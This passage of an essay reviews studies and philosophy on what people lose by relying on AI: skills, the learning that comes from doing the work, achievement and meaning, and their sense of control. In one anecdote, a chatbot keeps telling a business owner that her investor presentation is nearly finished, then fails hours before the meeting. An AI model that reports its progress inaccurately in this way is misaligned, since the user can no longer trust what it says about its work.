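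Both tools seemed very effective during practice, when students with the plain chatbot got grades 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with the guarded tutor got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group. Students who had used the guarded tutor avoided most of this harm, but they kept nothing close to their 127% advantage.

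Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 working programmers, most with at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

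The biggest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The instructions may have widened the gap. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Being told to work fast encourages people to let the assistant write everything, though plenty of employers give similar instructions. Shen and Tamkin expect an even greater loss with agents that write code on their own, because users then don't have to work out what to ask.

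Researchers in this field have trouble keeping participants from using AI when they are supposed to work without it. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help, so some of their participants may have cheated as well.

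A review of 72 studies in computing education, cited in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), repeatedly found that students finished more with AI but understood less. It also found that AI could help with explanations and debugging when teachers gave its use some structure.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect outside experiments by examining ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and move a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders,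 who are about ten. These figures come from 3.2 million interactions. In separate placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, so they had not simply become quicker.

The researchers then looked at what students remembered. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, that would drop to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

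Nobody recorded whether any of these students used AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why they improved so much only when unsupervised. The fall under supervision is less certain. It is estimated from 6,698 answers and could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 44%. It could also have a different cause, such as a decline in students' reading ability over the same years, which would have hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, the study fits the experiments well and suggests that their results are not just a product of artificial tasks.

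### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In all these studies, some people used the AI to avoid the work and others used it to get better at it. After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used it. Most (189) had mainly asked for answers, 82 had asked for hints or clarification, and 37 said they had not used it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results of people who were never given the AI.

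Participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so the comparison doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. People who ask for hints may already like fractions or be less inclined to give up. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but performance on easy problems is a poor guide to how someone will cope with hard ones.

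The 37 people who ignored the AI show how misleading the comparison can be. They solved 89% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Both groups had done the work themselves, so the assistant's answers can't explain the difference. Either people who ignore an available AI are unusual, or this small group did well by luck. Liu and colleagues call these findings "not necessarily causal".

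*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. In the study, 111 people finished a game with an AI coach and another 100 finished one without. None of the participants considered themselves skilled players. The coach had access to the best move and would reveal it on request. Afterwards, everyone played two similar endings alone.

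Players with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for those without. When both groups then played alone, those who had used the coach averaged a quarter of a disc more, a difference well within chance, so the help left no measurable benefit or harm. This differs from the fraction experiments, perhaps because the players with AI had missed only one game of unaided practice. Other possible reasons are that the coach was instructed to teach and that players had to send it at least five messages.

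Within the AI group, players who explained their thinking to the coach tended to do better on their own later, and players who asked for the next move tended to do worse. In one extreme case, a player asked where to go and then typed "now?" four times. They narrowly won the game with the coach but averaged only 24 discs alone. In another, a player explained why a move looked safe, and the coach pointed out that the opponent could capture along a diagonal. The player had not realised that diagonals counted, and the coach could correct the mistake only because the player had explained their thinking. They went on to average 36 discs. In a third, a player lost badly with the coach, complained that it was "not helpful", and then tied for the best unaided score in the study.

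The players chose how to talk to the coach, so those who thought aloud may be people who would have studied the board closely anyway. Li and colleagues had some measures of skill from before the coach appeared, and these did not account for the pattern. But the same measures barely predicted how well people played even without AI, so they are only weak evidence against this explanation.

Shen and Tamkin similarly sorted their programmers into six groups. The four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The highest average, 86%, came from a group of only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood.

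Stronger evidence comes from experiments where researchers decide what kind of help people get. Bastani and colleagues did this with their guarded tutor, so students' diligence can't explain why it did less harm than the plain chatbot. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, although the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant.

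Younger and disadvantaged students may benefit too. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a chatbot that adapted its help to primary pupils. The pupils got better at word problems, but the paper warns against generalising from a single study. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring, in which the AI was not allowed to supply answers, helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

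Professionals can also gain skill from AI, according to Steven Randazzo and colleagues, who studied 244 consultants solving a business problem with GPT-4. Their article in Fortune (2026) describes three ways of working. "Cyborgs", about 60% of the consultants, worked in constant dialogue with the AI. They learned how to get good work out of it and kept their own expertise. "Centaurs" used it for selected purposes, such as learning about an unfamiliar industry, and deepened their knowledge of business. "Self-automators" handed the work over and improved neither their use of AI nor their business knowledge. MIT Sloan reports that the centaurs also made the most accurate recommendations.

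The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been better consultants from the start. The researchers also drew largely on records of nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI during one task, which are better evidence of how people worked than of what they could do afterwards. Even so, the study is useful evidence that not every use of AI is delegation, since a centaur who asks how an industry makes its money still has to solve the client's problem.

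Much of the other research can't separate cause from effect either. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on deskilling as largely correlational or limited to small samples. Besides the experiment in Turkey, they cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse afterwards, and the effect lasted.

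### Losing a skill one already had

The students in Turkey and the programmers were learning something new, so any harm to them was a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one. To show that people lose skills, researchers have to measure what experienced people can do, let them use AI for a long time and then measure them again without it, which few have done.

The best-known attempt to answer this question concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using such a system routinely. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma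 fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

If the AI caused that fall, it is serious, because missed adenomas leave patients with a higher risk of cancer. But the doctors may have become busier, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. A before-and-after comparison can't separate such changes from the effect of the AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal that needs further testing. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues also concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

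A later trial did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

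The study by Pedersen and colleagues is the better test because they planned it in advance and deliberately took the AI away. It still can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Many of the doctors used the AI for only about a hundred colonoscopies, and losing a skill may take years of routine AI use. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

Some studies even suggest that doctors learn from the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but they reviewed past records of only six doctors. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, on another colonoscopy study, also interprets the data as reassuring.

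More contrary evidence comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems on average, as Shen and Tamkin report. When the assistant broke down, the workers were still faster than they had been before they started using it. One possible reason is that workers who read a suggested reply before using it see a good example every time. But Shen and Tamkin also cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not once it was gone. They had no data science skills to lose, but they had learned very little from using AI.

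### When a lost skill matters

Many adults who learned long division at school can no longer do it, and few of them mind, because they have calculators. If a cheap and reliable tool does a job, people who lose the skill may lose nothing they need, unless the effort was valuable in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people have goals at different levels and can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, someone who can't divide by hand can still keep to a budget.

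However, a calculator leaves more of the problem to its user than a chatbot does. Suppose a shop mixes three kilos of coffee at £12 a kilo with two kilos at £7, and a student has to find the price of a kilo of the mixture. With a calculator, she still has to work out that she should divide the total cost by the total weight. If she pastes the question into a chatbot, she gets the answer, £10, without having to work out the method. Mixture problems like this are among those on which ALEKS students now spend less time. So chatbots could do harm even if calculators did none.

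The harm also depends on who loses the skill and when. Liu and colleagues point out that children who don't understand fractions can't go on to algebra, though they accept that fractions look like something to leave to a calculator. The same tool that harms a ten-year-old can therefore be harmless to an accountant who has forgotten how to divide fractions but has already benefited from learning it.

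Finally, people can rely on a calculator without checking it because it gives the right answer. AI systems still make mistakes, and somebody has to notice them. The programmers who used AI were weakest at finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. A doctor who has stopped spotting adenomas can't tell when the AI has missed one. If AI systems became as dependable as calculators, individual users would need these skills less, though a society might still want some people who could take over when a system failed.

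The woman with the bad knee never knew any orthopaedics and may face a decision about surgery only once or twice in her life, so she loses little if she doesn't learn how surgeons choose between treatments. But she will need to work out whether advice suits her own life again and again, for her pension, her house and her next illness. None of these experiments measured whether people who leave that kind of judgement to AI get worse at it.

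## Do people need problems of their own to have a meaningful life?

Suppose a chatbot always gives the woman with the bad knee good advice, and she never loses a skill she needs. According to the first argument, she could still lose some of the purpose that people get from working on their own problems. Relying on the chatbot for her knee alone would make little difference, but she might also hand over her garden, her savings and the village history she has been writing for years. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be worse off if all of these turned out better than she could have managed.

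### Purpose and meaning

People have a purpose if they have something to do that matters. A life has meaning if it is worth valuing, and that depends on more than what someone currently has to do. A man who hates his job at a waterworks has a purpose, since the town needs clean water, but he may find little meaning in his life. A woman of ninety may have nothing left she has to do and still look back on a very meaningful life.

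Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), argued that people find meaning when they love something worth loving and can act on that love. The man at the waterworks does worthwhile work but doesn't love it. Wolf also imagined a woman who loves her pet goldfish so much that her life revolves around it, but a goldfish isn't worth that much love.

On this account, people who receive a solution lose meaning only if the problem was part of something they loved working on. The woman with the bad knee doesn't love orthopaedics, so she loses no meaning by taking good advice, and it may get her back to her village history sooner. If the chatbot wrote the history for her, she would have the book but lose the work she loves. People can also find meaning in things that aren't problems. Someone can visit a grandchild they love, or sing Schubert, without solving anything.

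Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a thought experiment about whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. Anyone who plugs into the "experience machine" has whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, and believes they are real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Some of this reluctance may come from a dislike of change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Of those who were told only that their real life was very different, about half chose to stay.

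Nozick's "result machine" is a closer match to a chatbot than his more famous experience machine, because the problems a chatbot helps with, such as a bad knee, really do get better. The result machine produces in the real world any result that its user would have produced. People who cared only about results would have no reason to refuse it. Nozick thought most people would still find it disturbing, because they want to live their own lives and not have a machine do it for them. But this objection is only convincing if the machine does nearly everything, since someone who uses it just for tax returns gives up very little of their life.

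### Who gets the credit?

One thing people might lose by using a result machine is achievement. The argument runs as follows.

1. An achievement is something difficult that a person brings about competently.
2. Achievements help to make a life meaningful, and working life in particular.
3. When an AI system does the difficult part, the person who asked for the result has not brought it about competently, or has not had to do anything difficult.
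4. So that person has the result but not the achievement, and has lost a source of meaning.

The definition in step 1 comes from Gwen Bradford, who sums up an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product (*Featured Philosop-her*, 2016). A blog post on Bradford's theory, *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), uses a lottery to explain why competence is needed. Winning a lottery is very hard, but nobody would call it a great achievement because all the winner did was buy a ticket.

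Although people usually try to avoid difficulty, Bradford argues that it is valuable because people use their will when they struggle with something difficult, and it is good for them to use such characteristically human abilities well. That is why a climber achieves something that a helicopter passenger doesn't, although both reach the summit and see the same view.

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) argues that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful and that automation opens "achievement gaps", in which something good happens but no person seems to deserve the credit. The idea mirrors the "responsibility gap", which opens when, for example, a self-driving car kills someone and no person seems to deserve the blame.

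In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard (2021) shares their general concern about meaningful work but thinks the claim about achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) separates a weak claim, that such gaps may appear, from a strong one, that people may have fewer chances of achievement at work overall. The weak claim could easily be true even if the strong one is false. For example, an accountant whose software does the sums can no longer take pride in adding up a long column correctly, but may use the time to save a client's business.

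Suppose a researcher types in a request for a cure for a cancer, an AI system designs a drug, and trials show that it works. The researcher has achieved very little, but that would be a terrible reason to keep the drug from patients, because their lives are worth more than the achievement.

A cure can still be a great loss to a scientist who was working on it. In an earlier essay, Wolf described a scientist whose life's work became useless because someone else announced the same medical breakthrough a few weeks sooner. This scientist would lose as much to a human rival as to an AI system, but a human rival would at least have the achievement, whereas perhaps nobody would if an AI system made the breakthrough. The system's builders would have some claim to it, and AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize, as Boyd notes in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council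 at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. However, a few builders could take the place of thousands of scientists who might each have achieved something.

Boyd also cites an argument that "AI will cure cancer" is too simple. Someone would have to recognise the cure, test it in patients, get it approved, manufacture it at scale and persuade insurers and doctors to adopt it. These steps are difficult, so people could still achieve a lot, at least until AI systems could do them too.

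It is harder to judge how much credit a person deserves for directing an AI system. On Bradford's account, that depends on how hard the person's own part was and how well they knew what they were doing. A film director may never touch the camera, but a good film is partly the director's achievement because directing is difficult and the director knows what each choice will do. Someone who spends months dividing a problem into parts, judging what the AI produces and throwing most of it away could claim credit on the same grounds, but someone who pastes in a famous problem and waits could not, especially if they have no idea whether the proof is right. As AI systems need less direction, the people who direct them will be able to claim less credit.

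### Growing by one's own effort

An achievement requires a result, but people can grow without getting one, as Gowers did when he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at age 11. Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and statesman, based a political theory on growth. In *The Limits of State Action*, written in the early 1790s, he argued that the true purpose of human beings is to develop their powers as fully and harmoniously as possible, and that they need freedom and a variety of situations to do so.

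Humboldt concluded that a government should keep its citizens safe but not look after their welfare. He thought people who get constant guidance soon stop using what initiative they have left. He also thought a labourer who tends a garden may own it in a truer sense than the idle person who enjoys its fruit.

In *On Liberty*, which takes its motto from Humboldt's book, Mill listed what people need in order to choose their own plan of life, including observation to see, reasoning and judgement to foresee, and self-control to keep to a decision. He wrote that people who let others choose for them need only an ape's ability to imitate. The experiments on learning with AI support part of this, since people who simply asked for answers tended to learn less. But no experiment has tested self-control or the choice of a plan of life.

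Humboldt was writing about governments, which people can't easily refuse, whereas nobody forces the woman to consult a chatbot. People also can't develop every power, so they have to choose which problems to work on. Boyd suggests asking which kinds of thinking are only about the destination and which are also about the journey. Doing a tax return is almost entirely about the destination, while writing a sermon is also about the journey, because a pastor who spends hours reflecting on it may become a better pastor. If AI writes the sermon, the congregation might even hear a better one, but the pastor will miss that reflection.

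Some philosophers mainly want answers, even though philosophy seems a clear case of thinking for its own sake. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and the risks of AI, has spent decades trying to work out how people could safely hand philosophical questions to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Dai would also love to have more humans who could answer such questions, and has suggested pausing AI so that people with genetically enhanced intelligence can first work out how to do philosophy well.

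This wish gives only limited support to the growth argument. Humans who could answer philosophical questions would be useful to Wei Dai because they could supply answers and help make sure a machine's were right. If people could be certain the machine was right, they would need such humans much less. Humboldt would still have wanted them, because he valued the development of human powers for its own sake.

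Wei Dai also said that he would gladly accept the ability to play like a concert pianist if it took almost no effort. If AI could give people such abilities, they could develop their powers without working on any problems. Someone replied that having something to say matters more to a musician than having fast fingers. A machine might not be able to give a musician something to say without also deciding what it was.

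### Difficulty by choice

When Mill was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted months. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls fearing that pleasure depended on struggle, so that people would stop enjoying life once reformers had made everyone free and comfortable. Wordsworth's poems helped him recover by giving him a joy that had nothing to do with struggle. Mill's life is therefore evidence for both sides, since he needed something to work for but later found he could be happy without a struggle.

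People who run out of problems can also make new ones. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but that wouldn't be golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines met every need, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. They could still build houses or search for scientific truths, but only as games, because better houses and the truths they sought would already be available.

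Chess offers a rough comparison, because computers can already solve its problems better than people can. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any human. People still play chess in enormous numbers because they want to find the best move themselves, even though a phone could show it to them at once.

People can go on achieving and growing in a game that machines have mastered, although someone whose goal was to be the best can no longer reach it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history. Lee retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Other players learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that the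 players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AlphaGo.

John Danaher, who co-wrote the paper on achievement gaps, takes this idea furthest in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. They could then seek achievement in games and virtual worlds, where difficulty and skill matter as much as they do at work. A brilliant chess combination meets Bradford's definition of achievement. But Danaher worries that AI could also cut people off from moral and intellectual goods outside work.

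*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that games supply the feeling of meaning without the stakes. Its example is a warehouse manager whose work matters because real trucks have to arrive and other people's livelihoods depend on it. In a perfect simulation, the manager would feel the same and still have achievements, but would have lost a purpose because it would no longer matter whether the trucks arrived. This is a fair point about solitary games, but it is weaker for a football team or a chess club, whose members depend on one another to turn up.

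Suits anticipated the problem at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagined that people in his utopia would come to feel that a life of games was hardly worth living. They would then persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones and that scientific problems already solved needed solving again.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes artificial purposes from natural ones. An artificial purpose, such as winning a game, is one that people take on, or give to someone else, in order to have a purpose. A natural purpose, such as feeding a hungry child, doesn't depend on anyone's wish to have something to do. Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that even much of what people do for leisure becomes unnecessary. For instance, a pill does everything for the body that exercise does. With such technology, most natural purposes would disappear.

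Bostrom thinks some natural purposes could survive, mainly where it matters who does something. If a son promised his father that he would tend the family grave himself, he would break that promise by leaving the work to a robot, even if the robot did it more neatly. Bostrom also points out that people would still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and ties to other people and to traditions. So a life with only artificial purposes could be very good, even if it contained less of one thing people value now.

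Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, took up similar questions in his essays on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. He pointed out that a video game would be no fun if it skipped straight to the victory screen. He therefore wanted the future to contain better problems rather than none. But he was less satisfied than Danaher with games alone. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in comfort while vastly more intelligent machines make most of the decisions that matter, and Yudkowsky complained that this left the humans as minor characters. He preferred a future in which AI might set fair and stable background rules but people improved their lives by their own efforts. People would then have problems whose outcomes mattered, but they would also endure some suffering that a more helpful machine could have prevented.

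### Losing what a life was built around

These replies suggest that people could have good lives without the problems they work on now. Scripter (2026) accepts this in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* but asks what would happen to people who had already built their lives around their work. Danaher and others say that workers who lose their jobs to AI could find meaning in hobbies, families, clubs or politics. Scripter replies that these sources of meaning may exist but be of no use to a particular person.

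One reason is social. Where most adults work and judge one another by their jobs, people who lose their jobs also lose standing, and may come to see themselves as failures. The other reason is personal. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", the undertakings that do most to give people a reason to go on living. People take years to develop these projects, and those years shape their skills and interests. A designer who loses her job to AI may agree that music is well worth devoting a life to, but have neither the training nor the desire to do so. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem".

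AI could make the problem worse because it could replace workers quickly and across a whole occupation. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack" and the loss of an entire kind of source a "meaning wipe". A truck driver who suddenly loses his job can usually look for another driving job. If self-driving trucks replaced nearly all drivers within a few years, he would have nowhere left to work as one. A basic income from the state could replace his pay, but it would not give him back the life he had identified with.

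Free time alone may not help. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also very poor and had little hope of finding work, so the study can't show what people with free time and a decent income would do.

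Scripter acknowledges three limits to his argument. It concerns a period of transition, and later generations who had never known work might have nothing to mourn. Some people would also adapt easily. Finally, the loss is only one downside of automation, and the benefits to everyone else might outweigh it.

His argument is also about people who lose their jobs, not people who choose to delegate a problem. The truck driver has to stop driving because his employer decided to automate, while the woman with the bad knee can go on writing her village history. The first argument is that people lose purpose by delegating, but those who lose the most may never have delegated anything.

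### What young mathematicians say

Mathematicians can refuse to use AI, but they can't stop other people from using it to solve the problem they are working on. To find out how this affected early-career mathematicians, three MIT graduate students surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). Of the respondents, 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reads one of the survey's charts as showing that 9% had become more likely to stay.

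The informal survey spread through departmental email lists, conference group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that it is not rigorous and that their own views may have influenced the questions. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. The 69.9% includes anyone whose chances had fallen at all, whether they had gone from nearly certain to fairly confident or had decided to leave.

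We also can't tell from that figure why people might leave. A young mathematician might leave because she didn't expect to find a job, or because she no longer saw the point of the work. Many respondents were worried about jobs. According to Romero, 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent job, and 7% thought it would make it easier. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc.

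We can separate the two kinds of loss by imagining that every respondent had a guaranteed job for life. The worry about the administrator would disappear, but some others would remain. One respondent was less concerned about getting a post than about what value they would bring to it in five or ten years. Another didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave, even if they could compete at it. A third had written papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI. The results were nice and looked good on a CV, but the respondent said, "I am not proud of them." Bradford's account would explain why, since difficult work done by someone else, or by a machine, is not one's own achievement.

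Others would have been happy if their jobs were guaranteed. One said they would be extremely excited about AI in mathematics, leaving aside job security, funding and damage to the environment. Another had never cared most about advancing the subject themselves, and wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." A third thought it inconsistent for people who see inherent beauty in mathematics to give it up just because AI does it better.

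Romero also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. The lower motivation could reflect career worries rather than lost meaning, since careers depend on publishing first and several respondents feared spending months on a problem that someone else would then solve with a single prompt. They might mind this much less if their jobs were guaranteed.

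Senior mathematicians already have secure jobs, and some are more cheerful about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems. This suggests security matters a great deal. But people like Baker also have decades of achievements, so security may not be the only reason.

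One survey question about the work itself described a future in which human mathematicians' main creative task was "proof digestion", which covers everything between checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, such as giving talks and writing survey articles. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that more than half of respondents would not want such a career. It also reports that respondents chose deep understanding and beauty more often than solving problems as their favourite aspects of mathematics.

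These two answers seem to conflict, since digesting a proof means coming to understand it, but one respondent's comment suggests how they might be compatible. This person compared reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two mountains without having touched the rock of the valley below. They know that the bridge is solid but not why it had to be there. People like this value the understanding that comes from their own failed attempts, so they can't get it from a finished proof. Money is a concern here too, because another respondent doubted that anyone would pay for digesting proofs on a large scale.

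Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that AI need not make mathematicians obsolete. They expect the profession to care less about who proved what first, a change Tao wants. They also want universities to base hiring more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and not on papers alone. If universities agreed, young mathematicians would have less reason to worry about their careers. Those who simply love finding proofs would still have lost something, although they could keep looking for them, as chess players still look for moves.

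Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief as one of the reactions among mathematicians. Scripter would expect grief in people who have lost something central to who they are. One respondent thought many colleagues were grieving and would feel more positive with time. That may be true of those who can find another way to love mathematics, but nobody has yet followed the respondents long enough to know.

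Some respondents thought their working lives had already improved. One felt less daunted by unsolved problems and got stuck less often, because AI kept supplying suggestions. But this person had also missed a few obvious observations that the AI hadn't suggested, because it was hard to keep looking for ideas with several already on the screen.

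## Who is in control when a person follows an AI's answer?

A mathematician can feel less daunted by a problem while an AI's suggestions steer the work. Researchers have mostly studied this feeling, which they can measure with a questionnaire. Whether people are in control depends on what they can do, including what they could do if the AI's advice turned out to be bad.

### Feeling in control

The best-known questionnaire on locus of control comes from the American psychologist Julian Rotter's *Generalized Expectancies for Internal Versus External Control of Reinforcement* (1966). It has 29 pairs of statements, and people choose the statement they agree with more in each pair. One pair contrasts the view that misfortunes come partly from bad luck with the view that they come from people's own mistakes. Six pairs serve only to disguise the purpose. On the other 23, people get a point for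 every "external" choice, so scores range from 0 for someone who always puts outcomes down to their own actions to 23 for someone who always puts them down to luck, fate or other people.

Rotter thought that people form this general expectation from experience and that it matters most in unfamiliar situations. It also affects how they learn. In the experiments he reviewed, people who believed a task depended on skill changed their expectations more after each success or failure than people who believed it depended on chance.

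A much shorter version has four statements. Two are internal, such as "If I work hard, I will succeed", and two are external, one about other people and one about fate. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) describes a study in which people completed this version before and after writing a paragraph, with or without help from GPT-4. Someone could finish the study more convinced that hard work leads to success even if GPT-4 had written most of their paragraph.

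Both questionnaires count luck and other people together as outside forces. For someone who relies on an AI provider, the two are very different, because a company may want something from its customers. Measuring them separately, as the psychologist Hanna Levenson did in the 1970s, would suit research on AI better.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) studied people who made plans and could ask an AI for advice. When they asked, 53% of their final plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 5% when they declined advice. People who had less confidence in their own planning, or more confidence in the AI, stayed closer to the advice. But confidence in a skill isn't the same as locus of control. A person may take a plan from the best planner available because they firmly believe that good planning determines how life turns out.

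People who defer to AI might feel less ownership of their judgements, although *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that the effects remain unclear. Many frequent users report feeling more capable. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in their homes and offices in New York, Berlin and Singapore. The most common experience was a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life, which often mattered more to people than the AI's accuracy. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept telling her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with bigger things, such as leaving a religious cult.

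People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains, but Isaac, a young man in Singapore, reported none. He said his upbringing had taught him that he had some control over his career, friendships and health, and he used AI only to look things up. He would probably score as internal on Rotter's questionnaire, and AI could add little to the sense of control he already had.

Beacock and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, accept that some of the gains may be illusory. They recruited only daily users, so they would have missed anyone who had felt less capable with AI and stopped using it. Even the people who felt more powerful in their own lives generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over the job market, the government or AI itself.

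### Confidence in a wrong answer

An experiment can test whether people's confidence falls when the AI is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

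People working alone got 45.8% right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and only 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about four times out of five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own without checking it, which is different from using a calculator only for the arithmetic.

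People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. They had some reason to be more confident, since they got about half the puzzles right, slightly more than people working alone. But the difference in confidence was about twice the difference in accuracy. Chatbot users who had been given more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

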